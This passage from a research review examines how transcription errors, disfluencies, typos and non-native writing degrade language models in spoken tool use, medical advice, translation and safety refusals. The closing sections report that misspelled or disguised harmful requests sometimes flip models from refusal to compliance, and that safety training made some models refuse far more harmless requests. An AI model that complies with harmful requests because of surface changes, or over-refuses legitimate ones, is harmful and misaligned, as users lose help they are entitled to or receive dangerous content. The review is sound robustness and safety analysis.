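Code gives much less context. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied programmers' spoken questions about existing code, with students in India in mind. They translated 4,500 written English questions into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Gujarati, and had a synthetic voice read them. One question was how to convert a string called "order_id" to lowercase. A speaker has to pronounce the name as "order underscore i d", and the transcript may keep those as separate words. Technical terms can also turn into ordinary words, such as "ASCII" into "ask key".

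Spelling conventions cause a further problem. The function names "getUserInfo" and "get_user_info" sound the same, so even a perfect recording doesn't show which one the speaker meant. Havare and colleagues report that recognition errors substantially worsened the answers to questions about code. Having GPT-4o-mini correct the transcripts before the questions were answered improved both the transcripts and the answers. The same model had translated the questions, which may have made the corrections easier than they would be with real speakers. A general model can recover "ASCII" from common knowledge, but it would need access to the project's files to determine which spelling of a function name is right.

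Whisper also writes sentences that nobody said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes recordings of people with the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% (roughly 50 clips) were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

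Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, like a language model. When the audio contains little speech, it can keep generating plausible text unrelated to the sound. This may be more dangerous than a garbled word, because a fluent sentence contains no obvious error for the user or the answering model to detect.

Speech recognisers can invent text even when the audio contains no speech. Word error rate can't measure these mistakes because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero, so researchers count how often the recogniser writes anything. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips. Common inventions included acknowledgements, applause markers and phrases typical of subtitles. The study lists the most frequent ones so that software can find and remove them.

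Several methods now reduce the problem. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% without making normal transcription less accurate. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) lowered the rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3% by altering Whisper's internal activations while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). Their starting rate was about twice the 40.3% above, even though both tests used large-v3, so the figures depend greatly on which sounds are tested.

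Newer recognisers can still produce text from audio that contains only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested fine-tuned versions of three newer recognisers on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) found that Whisper still produced sentences from room tone, music and other sounds.

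The same paper warns that Whisper's defects can spread, because developers have trained other recognisers on its transcripts. The evidence for this is mixed. Distil-Whisper was trained on Whisper's transcripts, yet *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that it invents less text than Whisper does in long recordings. These rates cannot be used to tell whether Koenecke and colleagues' 1% has fallen, because a clip without speech is a different test from a pause mid-conversation.

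### Rewriting and cleaning a transcript

HIVE's compressed questions imitate a dictation tool that tidies up too much. Hu and colleagues told the rewriting model to make each question as short and direct as possible, and let it reorder the facts. In the example about Miguel's paper, the model moved the question to the front and merged both facts into one clause. On average, the compressed questions were 38% shorter than the written originals.

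Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B each original question and its rewrite to check whether the two had the same meaning. They told it to ignore differences in wording and order, and to reject the rewrite if any fact, quantity, relationship or condition had changed. Replacing "at least" with "above", for example, counts as a change. Even on the compressed questions that passed this check, the loss was 14.9%.

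This is a better estimate of the harm from compression than the loss on all questions, but it is still rough. The model judged its own rewrites, and counting only the questions it accepted changed another result in a way that is hard to explain. Moving the question in front of the facts, without changing the wording, lowered performance by 3.0% over all questions but by 23.3% over the accepted ones. Hu and colleagues say the check makes little difference except for compression, so the 23.3% may be a mistake in the paper. If it is correct, the accepted questions are not a representative sample.

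Milder tidying made little difference. When the model tightened the wording but kept the facts in order, the loss was 7.0%, close to the 7.4% for the untouched conversational version. Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation tools to remove hesitations sparingly and leave the structure alone. Their results support this advice as a way to avoid the damage from compression, but not as a way to get better answers than the raw transcript would produce. The researchers didn't test a real dictation product, which may use a far stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B.

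*Mind the Pause* (Kumar, Gain and Ekbal, 2026) argues for correcting disfluencies in transcripts. The researchers transcribed Hindi, Bengali and Marathi podcasts and interviews with two speech recognisers, including Whisper, and found a disfluency in about 30% of the sentences. Native speakers then wrote 100 questions per language about passages that had both a fluent and a disfluent version, and rated two small models' answers from 1 to 5. Average ratings were 0.42 to 0.66 points lower for the disfluent passages. The paper's introduction gives a larger range, 0.5 to 1.6, which its detailed results don't support. No average was above 2.8 even for fluent passages, so the models struggled with the task regardless. Disfluencies also lowered translation scores by 2.0 to 4.7 BLEU points.

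Kumar and colleagues' fluent versions had no fillers, repetitions or false starts, whereas HIVE removed only fillers and left the rambling sentences in place. This difference could explain why deleting fillers recovered nothing in HIVE. Both results are consistent with sentence structure mattering more than fillers.

In the correction system of Kumar and colleagues, a small model labels each word as fluent or disfluent, then a language model with 3 billion parameters uses the labels to rewrite the sentence. Training penalizes the language model for repeating words labelled as disfluent. On real Hindi transcripts, this penalty raised the BLEU score of the version based on Qwen2.5, which measures overlap with a human correction, from 84.2 to 91.1. Kumar and colleagues also claim that the system's corrections recover most of the quality lost in answers and translations. However, the results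 they cite compare only the disfluent and fluent versions, not the corrected text.

In the first step, the labelling model found 99% of the disfluent words in real Bengali transcripts, but 14% of the words it marked were fluent. It labelled every word correctly in only a third of the sentences. A tool that deleted every marked word would often remove part of what the speaker meant.

Even a genuine filler can carry information. In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) trained classifiers to label what each remark does, such as asking a question, acknowledging the other speaker or holding the floor. They used transcripts of telephone conversations, meetings and call-centre calls. "Heavy" cleaning, which removed fillers, capitals and punctuation and expanded informal spellings, lowered the average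 score of all five neural classifiers on all three collections.

One classifier, RoBERTa, scored 0.593 on the original meeting transcripts, 0.550 without fillers and 0.485 after heavy cleaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its score still fell when the researchers removed only "um", "uh" and "erm", so even these sounds helped to identify what a speaker was doing. On call-centre transcripts, however, the loss nearly disappeared when the researchers kept words like "mhm", which often made up the whole remark. Removing only fillers from telephone conversations had mixed effects.

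These were small classifiers with a narrow task, so the scores don't predict how a chat model would answer. Still, if an assistant asks whether to go ahead with a payment and the user replies "mhm", a tool that deletes such sounds would pass on an empty message.

Speech recognition errors can do more damage than cleaning up a transcript. When Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam tested their meeting classifiers on real transcripts from a small version of Whisper, with a word error rate of 41%, scores fell by 0.14 to 0.28. The classifiers had been trained only on accurate transcripts, which may explain part of the drop.

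### Spoken requests that lead to actions

An assistant that can book tickets may act on the wrong request, which may do more harm than a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question. Lin and colleagues tested six systems on 100 recordings of real people asking for help with travel, money, housing and online orders. The 12 speakers included native speakers of English and people with Korean and Russian backgrounds. To pass, a system had to call exactly the right simulated tools, such as one for finding flights and another for buying a ticket, and give each the right details.

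| System | All tasks | Tasks with a self-correction | Spoke before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 14.1% |
| Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthetic voice | 45% | 18% | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 25.5% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 35% | 47.9% |

Changes of mind, such as the one from New York to Boston, were difficult for most systems. Lin and colleagues call self-correction one of the most consistent failures, although it was the lowest-scoring of their five types of disfluency for only three of the six systems. The samples are also small. The paper lists 21 requests with self-corrections, but its percentages match fractions of 17, so one request changes a score by about 6 points. Scores of 59% and 18% would then be ten successes and three.

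The benchmark includes no fluent versions of its requests, so a low score could reflect task difficulty as well as disfluency. Difficulty clearly mattered, since GPT-Realtime passed 75% of the easy tasks and 43% of the hard ones, while the chained system passed 64% and 23%.

The chained system's score on self-corrections is surprising, because Liu and colleagues' combination of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 99% of its accuracy on them. Their recordings used a clear synthetic voice, and the model only had to answer the last question. In Lin and colleagues' test, the chained system had to keep the parts of the request that still applied, replace one detail and use the new value in several tool calls. Timing probably also contributed, because the chained system often started speaking before the user had finished. If a system treats a pause as the end of the request, it may receive "New York" without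 "make that Boston".

Some systems call a tool before they speak. In 41.6% of cases, Grok made its first call before the user had finished speaking, compared with 10.8% for GPT-Realtime. An early search for flights saves time and is harmless if the assistant can search again, but an early purchase or cancellation may be impossible to undo.

Later work has tried to reduce this risk without making the user wait in silence. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) splits the assistant into a part that talks with the user and a part that calls tools. The talking part may say "Okay, I am here" during a pause, but it keeps listening, so the tool call usually includes the complete request. On the same recordings, a version of Ultravox that waits for its turn did better on some measures, which the paper attributes to Ultravox not calling tools too early.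 Waiting only helps if the system can tell a pause from the end of a request, and the chained system's interruptions show that this is still difficult.

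## Patients, non-native writers and other languages

An average accuracy loss of two percentage points can mean that every user gets slightly worse answers, or that most users lose nothing and a few lose a lot. If nine users in ten make almost no mistakes and lose no accuracy, while the tenth misspells every fifth word and loses 20 points, the average loss is two points. People who are writing in a second language or have little typing practice are more likely to be among the few who lose a lot.

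Average accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally. A chatbot that sends a healthy person to the doctor wastes that person's afternoon, but telling someone with a serious illness to stay at home may do permanent harm. A model can make dangerous mistakes more often and minor ones less often with no change in its accuracy.

### Medical advice

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the symptoms. Overall accuracy stayed the same, but the models more often advised patients to look after themselves at home when clinicians had judged that they needed care.

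The messages came from 61 cancer cases, each pairing a summary written by GPT-4 with a patient's question, and from 147 health questions on Reddit. The researchers had removed cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically. Four models replied as if they were doctors: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion parameters. The researchers then used Llama 3 8B to label whether each reply advised managing the condition at home, visiting a clinic, or having a test or referral.

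Each model answered every message three times with random sampling, so some advice changed even when the message hadn't. The researchers subtracted this noise floor. The table shows the remaining change, in percentage points, in advice to manage the condition at home. The last column covers only cases with a clinician's verdict, so it can exceed the column before it.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to "stay at home" | Wrongly changed to "stay at home" |
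|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant tone ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

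Dramatic language had the largest effect in every column. Typos changed the advice about as often as most other alterations did, but the increase in advice to stay at home was too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the extra changes seem to have been towards more care. Typos raised the rate of wrong advice to stay at home by 1.8 points, a statistically significant increase but the smallest of the nine. They also made advice to visit a clinic slightly less common, though the resulting increase in mistakes could be due to chance.

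Typos therefore account for little of the lost care, most of which comes from changes to tone, gender and formatting. The paper's summary also gives a somewhat larger overall effect than its detailed results. In the summary, advice to stay at home rises by about 5% and wrong advice to do so by about 4%, but the increases average 3.8% and 3.6% across the nine alterations.

The typos were not very realistic. A program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, slightly above the error rate of people typing on phones. But it chose the letters at random, sometimes putting a capital in the middle of a word ("feWw"), and never dropped or swapped letters.

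The effects of tone are harder to interpret than those of spelling, because Llama 3 8B made the messages longer when it rewrote them to sound dramatic or hesitant. A human doctor might also reasonably respond differently to "I think I've developed a rash", but would have no reason to do so because "few" was misspelt.

Random sampling could have affected the ranking of the alterations, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the test with sampling switched off. This check can't confirm the main results because the paper's account of it contradicts itself. According to the text, the altered messages changed 24% of the advice on average, compared with an assumed 0% for unaltered ones. But the accompanying results list 24% for the unaltered messages too, and 24.8% for typos.

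#### Differences by gender

Under most alterations, the models changed their advice on visiting a clinic more often for women than for men, and more often stopped recommending visits to women that clinicians considered necessary. Advice on managing a condition at home varied more for men, but the models were still more likely to wrongly advise women to stay home. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

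That last result needs checking against the test data. In the paper's online version, the example message with extra spaces contains the stray word "male" in several places, although the patient is a woman. This may be a typesetting error, but if the models also received the word, the test changed a gender cue as well as the spacing.

The researchers also removed all mention of gender and had each model predict it. Even the best model was right only 55% of the time, but the advice differed between patients the models classified as men and those they classified as women. The predicted gender may have affected the advice, or the models may have predicted gender from the illness. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it classified as women, so its two groups may have differed in how ill they were.

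#### Diagnosis and a follow-up with human readers

The same team asked the models to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Typos lowered accuracy by about 7%, whether the model received the written case or questioned a simulated patient. Every other alteration lowered it by 5% to 9%. Writing everything in lower case did slightly more harm than typos when the model read the written case.

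Such different changes surprisingly had nearly the same effect. GPT-4 played the patient in the conversations and would probably have corrected many typos when it described the case in its own words, but accuracy fell just as much. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models are brittle in general, though the paper doesn't rule out that the similarity came from some unnoticed difference between the altered and original runs.

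*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of medical cases. The versions varied in gender, tone and format but included no typos, so the study can't confirm the typo results. On average, the models recommended that patients manage at home about 37 percentage points less often than the students did. A model this cautious might send too many patients to a clinic even if typos made it slightly less careful.

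The follow-up reports that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. The researchers measured this with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the altered one. This is a poor measure for a model that almost never recommends staying at home. A model that always answered "no" would score zero, the worst possible result, even though its advice never changed. The students also agreed with one another less than the models did, which makes it harder to say which advice was correct.

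All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. MIT News quotes Gourabathina as saying that developers often train and test models on exam questions, but people use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. The advice test is closer to that use, but it measured the effect of typos added by a program, not typos made by patients.

### People writing in a second language

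Someone who learned English as an adult may misspell words by ear, use simple phrasing, or both. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) imitated these habits in translation prompts. They altered the English instruction but not the language names or the text to be translated. The spelling errors included letter confusions that earlier research had found in both native and second-language writers. A language model drafted the simplified phrasing, and the researchers edited it.

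The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs: Czech and Ukrainian, German and English, and English and Chinese. The table shows the correlation between translation quality and the similarity of the altered instruction to the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality consistently fell as the instruction became less similar to the original.

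| Error in the instruction | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters (a comparison) | Reaajaky fgo trormm | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | Tranzlate thees from | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with misspellings | The two kinds combined | 0.65 |
| Misspellings and typos | Trranslate ti from | 0.49 |
| Simplified wording with misspellings | The two kinds combined | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | German version of this pls | 0.44 |
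| Simplified wording | Make this text in German | 0.18 |

These figures measure how consistently quality fell with each kind of error, not how much it fell. They suggest that spelling matters more than fluency. With one of the four instructions tested, simplified wording was associated with better translations. The choice between those four correctly spelled instructions also affected quality more than most of the realistic errors did.

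The translations often stayed about the same. Scores fell mainly because models added unwanted text, such as a repeat of the original sentence, or answered in the wrong language. Gemini added explanations of its word choices more often as the errors increased. A person can ignore an extra explanation or even find it useful, but it lowers the automatic score. For GPT-4o-mini, however, lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

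Schmidtová and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to grade translations from 0 to 100. When the grading instruction was misspelled, the model's grades agreed slightly less with those of human judges. The effect was much clearer with one of the two instructions than with the other.

This is encouraging for someone who pastes in a clean document and writes a clumsy request above it. It is weaker evidence about a patient describing symptoms in a second language, because the errors would then affect the facts the model needs. The researchers also used simulated errors because real ones are hard to obtain, and they didn't distinguish between learners with different first languages.

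### Typos in languages other than English

Many people write to a model in their first language, which avoids the problems of writing in a second. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, the MulTypo team compared eight languages with one typo per ten words. The table shows what share of its score on typo-free text each model family lost.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
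|---|---|---|---|
| English | None (gained 2.0%) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | None (gained 0.2%) | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

The team concludes that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training text and in those written in the Latin alphabet. The results for English, German and French mostly fit this conclusion, as do the larger losses in Hindi and Bengali. But the team's claim that English is consistently among the most robust languages doesn't hold for Qwen, which lost less performance in four other languages. Greek has its own alphabet, yet models lost about as little in it as in German. Russian has abundant training text, yet two of the three model families lost more in Russian than in any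 other language.

Some of these differences may come from the tests. A language needed results from only three of the datasets to be included, so the mix of tasks varied between languages. A language without an arithmetic test might therefore look more robust than it is. OLMo's small loss in Bengali is also misleading, because its clean score there was only 20.3 and had little room to fall.

Typos also account for a small part of the disadvantage for people who write in Bengali. On text without typos, Qwen scored 62.3 in English and 38.3 in Bengali, a gap of 24 points. With typos in both languages, the gap was about 27 points.

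Typos also harmed Gemma's translations less when it translated from English than when it translated into English. The typos were in the source text, so this fits the idea that the models can repair English words more easily than words in most other languages. Typos would do more harm to a Tamil speaker's message being translated into English than to an English speaker's message being translated into Tamil.

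Errors from Wikipedia's edit history gave the opposite result. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, who collected these errors in WikiTypo, inserted them into two tasks and tested nine older models with up to 13 billion parameters, each trained further for the task it performed. The models lost less than one point on average when classifying what a user wants, such as playing an album. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, they lost an average of 8.0 points in English but only 4.0 to 5.8 in German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish.

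The English test was probably harder. It had almost twice as many altered verbs as the German, Spanish or French test, and changing a verb is more likely to change what a sentence means. Errors affected 14% of the words in English and 9% in Hindi, for which the collection had far fewer misspellings. The number of errors doesn't fully explain the gap between languages, since Turkish had slightly more errors than English but scores fell about half as much. The gap also shrank in larger models, and the largest lost 5.3 points in English and between 3.4 and 5.1 in the other languages.

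MulTypo's results are better for comparing languages because its program used the same typo rate in each. However, they cover only small open models, and the simulated typos may be more realistic in some languages than in others. Arabic readers, for example, found MulTypo's errors no more natural than random ones.

### Whether models respond to the errors or to the writer

Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology. A model might read every word correctly but change its advice because it infers from the typos that the writer has little education or comes from another country, so their results may not reflect a failure to read misspelt words.

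Their results show that models do respond to information about the writer. Swapping a patient's gender, with the spelling left intact, changed the advice on home management slightly more often than typos did. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It locates where three open models represent a patient's gender internally and shows that altering this representation changes predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. Neither result shows that typos work in the same way, or that models react to education or origin as they do to gender.

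The translation tests suggest that the damage can be explained without cues about the writer. Random letters don't point to any particular group of people, yet quality fell at least as consistently with them as with realistic misspellings. Simplified wording, a clear sign of a learner, had the weakest relationship with quality. But a writer's identity has little bearing on a translation, so the explanation for medical advice could be different.

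An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the spelling and the writer's stated background independently. Each patient's message would appear with and without typos, and both versions would be paired with different notes about the patient, such as one describing a native speaker with a degree and one describing a recent immigrant who left school early. Another version would include a note attributing the typos to a faulty keyboard.

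| Change to the message | If the model misreads the words | If the model judges the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Different background, no typos | Advice stays the same | Advice changes |
| Typos added, background stated | Advice changes as much as it does without the note | Advice changes less than it does without the note |
| Typos added, faulty keyboard blamed | Advice changes as much as it does without the explanation | Advice changes less than it does without the explanation |

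Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the results would show how much each contributes. Each version would need repeated runs, because the effects in the medical study were only a few points above the noise floor.

Neither Gourabathina and colleagues nor Schmidtová and colleagues ran this experiment. *Robust or Suggestible?* covers the part in the first row of the table by testing whether two models change their predictions about harmful drug reactions when a description states the person's education, language or other background. Researchers could also adapt the method used for gender. They could look for an internal representation of education, add typos to a message, and hold that representation fixed. If the advice then stopped changing, the model had probably been responding to the writer's apparent education. This may be difficult, because the researchers who studied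 gender found that race was represented less compactly and was harder to alter.

The explanation affects which remedy would work. Correcting the spelling before the model receives a message would remove both the misspelt words and what they suggest about the writer, although simple phrasing would still give a clue. Training a model to process typos better would prevent only the misreadings, and the model could still give worse answers to people whose writing suggests they are uneducated.

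## Whether models refuse the same requests when they contain errors

A typo can also affect whether a model refuses a request. Refusal is stable if, for both harmful and harmless requests, errors change the model's decisions no more often than rerunning the error-free requests does.

Let *b* be the number of requests that a model refuses when they are error-free but complies with when they contain errors, and *c* the number that change the other way. Across *n* requests, the flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/*n* and the net change in compliance is (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

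### Why a refusal rate is not enough

Errors can lead to four kinds of bad outcome, and a simple count of refusals can't tell most of them apart.

| Outcome | What the model does | Counts as a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Understands a harmful request and gives usable help | No |
| Unnecessary refusal | Declines a harmless request | Yes |
| Misunderstanding | Answers a different request | Usually not |
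| Garbled answer | Writes text too broken to be useful | No |

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may be giving more harmful answers, or more confused and irrelevant ones. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had people read 44 responses to harmful requests that the model had not effectively refused. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe.

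Altering a request can reduce both refusals and harmful compliance. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, in plain text and in six altered forms. Most of the alterations were disguises rather than mistakes. When digits replaced some of the letters, safe responses fell from 77% to 60% and harmful compliance fell from 23% to 2%, while misunderstandings rose from almost none to 36%. In one case, a model mistook the digits in an altered word for the dimensions of an image.

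Maddula also tracked the 343 plain requests that had produced harmful answers. When rewritten with digits in place of letters, 242 led to misunderstandings, 67 to safe responses, 26 to harmful answers and eight to responses that couldn't be classified. Harmful answers fell mostly because the models failed to read the requests, and a stronger model might read them and comply. The exact split is uncertain because the automatic judge labelled responses as misunderstandings more readily than a human reader did. Mistral 7B also produced 85% of all the harmful answers, so the totals are weak evidence about the other four models.

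Safety classifiers can also make the opposite mistake and label garbled text harmful. *SafeStart* (2026) studied a method that reduces computation by using fewer of a model's internal components for each token. With the most severe cut, the share of responses that the guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful rose by 30 percentage points. However, 67 of the 147 responses newly labelled harmful were degenerate text, and the increase was only 1.5 points when measured with a second classifier. Heavy typos could cause the same false alarms if they made a model's answers incoherent.

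### How much refusals vary without errors

*SafeStart* also reran the unmodified model on the same harmful requests (about 470, judging by the paper's percentages). Only one verdict changed in each direction, so there is very little noise and even a small effect is visible.

Other set-ups give much less consistent results. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B responded to 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Although the wording never changed, the model used as judge gave at least two different verdicts on 32% of the requests. At a single temperature, the share ranged from 5% to 24%. With a different model as judge, the 32% fell to 27%.

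These shares aren't directly comparable with the share of verdicts that differ between one clean and one mistyped version, because they come from many runs, and each additional run raises the chance of seeing at least one change. But they show that, without repeated runs of the clean version, a typo can seem to have made a model comply with a request that it refuses only about half the time anyway.

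### Typos in harmful requests

*Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary errors affect safety by giving several open models harmful requests with realistic changes, including typos and paraphrases. Some safe responses became unsafe, and some unsafe responses became refusals. The abstract describes this as instability but gives no rates for these changes and mentions no reruns of the original requests. It therefore supports the claim that errors don't push every model towards compliance, but not an estimate of how often errors change a response.

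When David and colleagues checked whether typos preserved a prompt's meaning, they also recorded refusal flips, where a model refuses the clean or the edited version of a request but not both. They tested 50 harmful requests on three models with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, comparing each clean request with a lightly edited version and with one that had a typo in every second word. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to assess one request.

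Of the 294 remaining pairs, 15 moved from refusal to compliance and 12 moved the other way. This means 9.2% of pairs flipped, but compliance rose by a net of only 1 percentage point. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that typos make models more compliant overall.

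Zenity Labs' blog post draws a more worrying conclusion, that about 5% of malicious pairs moved from refusal to compliance when every second word had a typo. The 15 flips are 5% of the pairs only if the total includes the lightly edited versions. If all 15 came from the heavy typos, the rate for that condition would be 10%. The paper also gives rates of 20%, 16% and 8% for the three models under heavy typos, and seems to present them as moves towards compliance. Together they would amount to about 22 flips, more than the 15 counted, so they probably include moves towards refusal.

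The researchers add that they "did not pursue this hard" and call the data "suggestive". That caution is appropriate for several reasons:

- They didn't report rerunning the clean requests. The models always chose the most probable token, which reduces variation but doesn't remove it. The noise floors of 1.0% to 4.3% in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* would account for 3 to 13 of the 27 flips, though that study used a different set-up.
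- The judge saw at most the first 200 tokens from two of the models, which may not show whether a response became harmful.
- In the paper's one worked example of lost refusal, Llama declined to help and then offered general information about security measures. Zbib and colleagues might have classed that as a mixed response.
- Typos in half of all words are far more than people normally make.

SORRY-Bench, an earlier collection of harmful requests by Xie and colleagues, also tests refusals this way by including versions with misspellings and slang. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that models comply more often when harmful requests come in varied styles and formats. That finding covers many kinds of variation, so it doesn't show how much misspellings or slang contributed.

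No benchmark from 2026 appears to have repeated the misspelling test on current models. The closest successor is *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which takes requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose and words each one in five ways, all correctly spelled. On average, models responded safely to all five versions in 53% of cases and unsafely to all five in 21%. In the remaining 25%, safety varied across the versions, either because of the wording or by chance, since a model can also answer the same wording differently.

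The little evidence from larger models also concerns wording. The aithos blog post *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* describes an insider-trading scenario that seven models faced 300 times per version. The GPT and Claude models refused to trade every time, while the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models often agreed, at rates that varied greatly with small changes in wording. One scenario can't show that the GPT and Claude models are robust in general, but it suggests that results from one model family may not apply to another.

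### Noisy and dialectal Arabic

Zinjad and colleagues describe changes only to harmful requests. David and colleagues also tested harmless ones but counted refusal flips only among the harmful pairs, so neither study shows how often typos cause unnecessary refusals. Zbib and colleagues measured how often five models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, refused 210 harmful and 520 harmless requests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. They then repeated the test in two dialects, in text with inserted errors, and in Arabizi, which writes Arabic in Latin letters. The table gives unweighted averages over the five models, before any additional safety training.

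| Form of Arabic | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91% | 9% |
| Levantine | 85% | 11% |
| With errors | 84% | 19% |
| Egyptian | 83% | 16% |
| Arabizi | 50% | 24% |

When requests contained errors, the models refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, which suggests that they had become less able to tell the two apart. On average, refusals of harmless requests rose by 11 points, while refusals of harmful ones fell by 8 points.

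Errors affected the models' refusals differently. When requests contained errors, ALLaM 7B refused 34% of the harmless ones, up from 11%, and 92% of the harmful ones, down from 95%. Qwen2.5 7B refused 10% of the harmless ones, up from 4%, and 73% of the harmful ones, down from 89%. Testing only harmful requests would have made ALLaM look almost unaffected and missed its rise in unnecessary refusals.

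Zbib and colleagues didn't report rerunning the standard requests, so we don't know how much the results vary between identical runs. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because all five models moved in the same direction on both measures. A bigger concern is whether the errors are realistic, since a script inserted them and the researchers have no record of how it worked. Annotators checked 30 of the altered requests and judged 22 natural or mostly natural, six understandable but unnatural, and two invalid or changed in meaning. The automatic judge also mislabelled about one in eight responses to the altered requests.

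#### What safety training changed

The researchers then trained each model further on refusals of harmful requests, all in standard Arabic. When trained on refusals alone, three of the five models refused more than 80% of harmless requests within ten training steps, and the other two did so by step 30. Mixing in helpful answers to ordinary requests prevented this.

The next table shows each model's refusal rates before and after the best mixed training the researchers found for it. They chose the mixture that led the model to refuse the fewest harmless requests while refusing about 90% of harmful ones. The standard Arabic figures don't match those in the previous table because they come from a different, larger set of 12,077 requests.

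| Model | Standard, harmful | Standard, harmless | Arabizi, harmful | Arabizi, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86% → 92% | 19% → 17% | 70% → 75% | 45% → 43% |
| Fanar 9B | 75% → 90% | 29% → 14% | 44% → 53% | 3% → 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% → 93% | 11% → 22% | 84% → 89% | 50% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% → 93% | 10% → 23% | 23% → 35% | 15% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% → 92% | 8% → 19% | 30% → 43% | 8% → 11% |

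After the training, ALLaM and Fanar refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones in standard Arabic. The other three models also refused more harmful requests, but they refused more than twice as many harmless requests as before. The training helped less in Arabizi, where refusals of harmful requests rose by 5 to 13 points, compared with 6 to 23 in standard Arabic. Three of the models still refused at most slightly more than half of the harmful requests in Arabizi.

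For the dialects and the text with errors, Zbib and colleagues report results only from before training. Arabizi is a normal way of writing, not a set of mistakes, so its results are a rough guide at best to how the training affected responses to misspelt requests. Still, they suggest developers can't assume that refusals learned from clean text will carry over fully to other written forms.

### Why the form of a request matters

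Klerings and colleagues tested whether a request's grammatical form affects whether models refuse it, even when the meaning stays the same. They started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all written as commands, and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms, including questions and statements. They then sampled ten responses to each harmful version from 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

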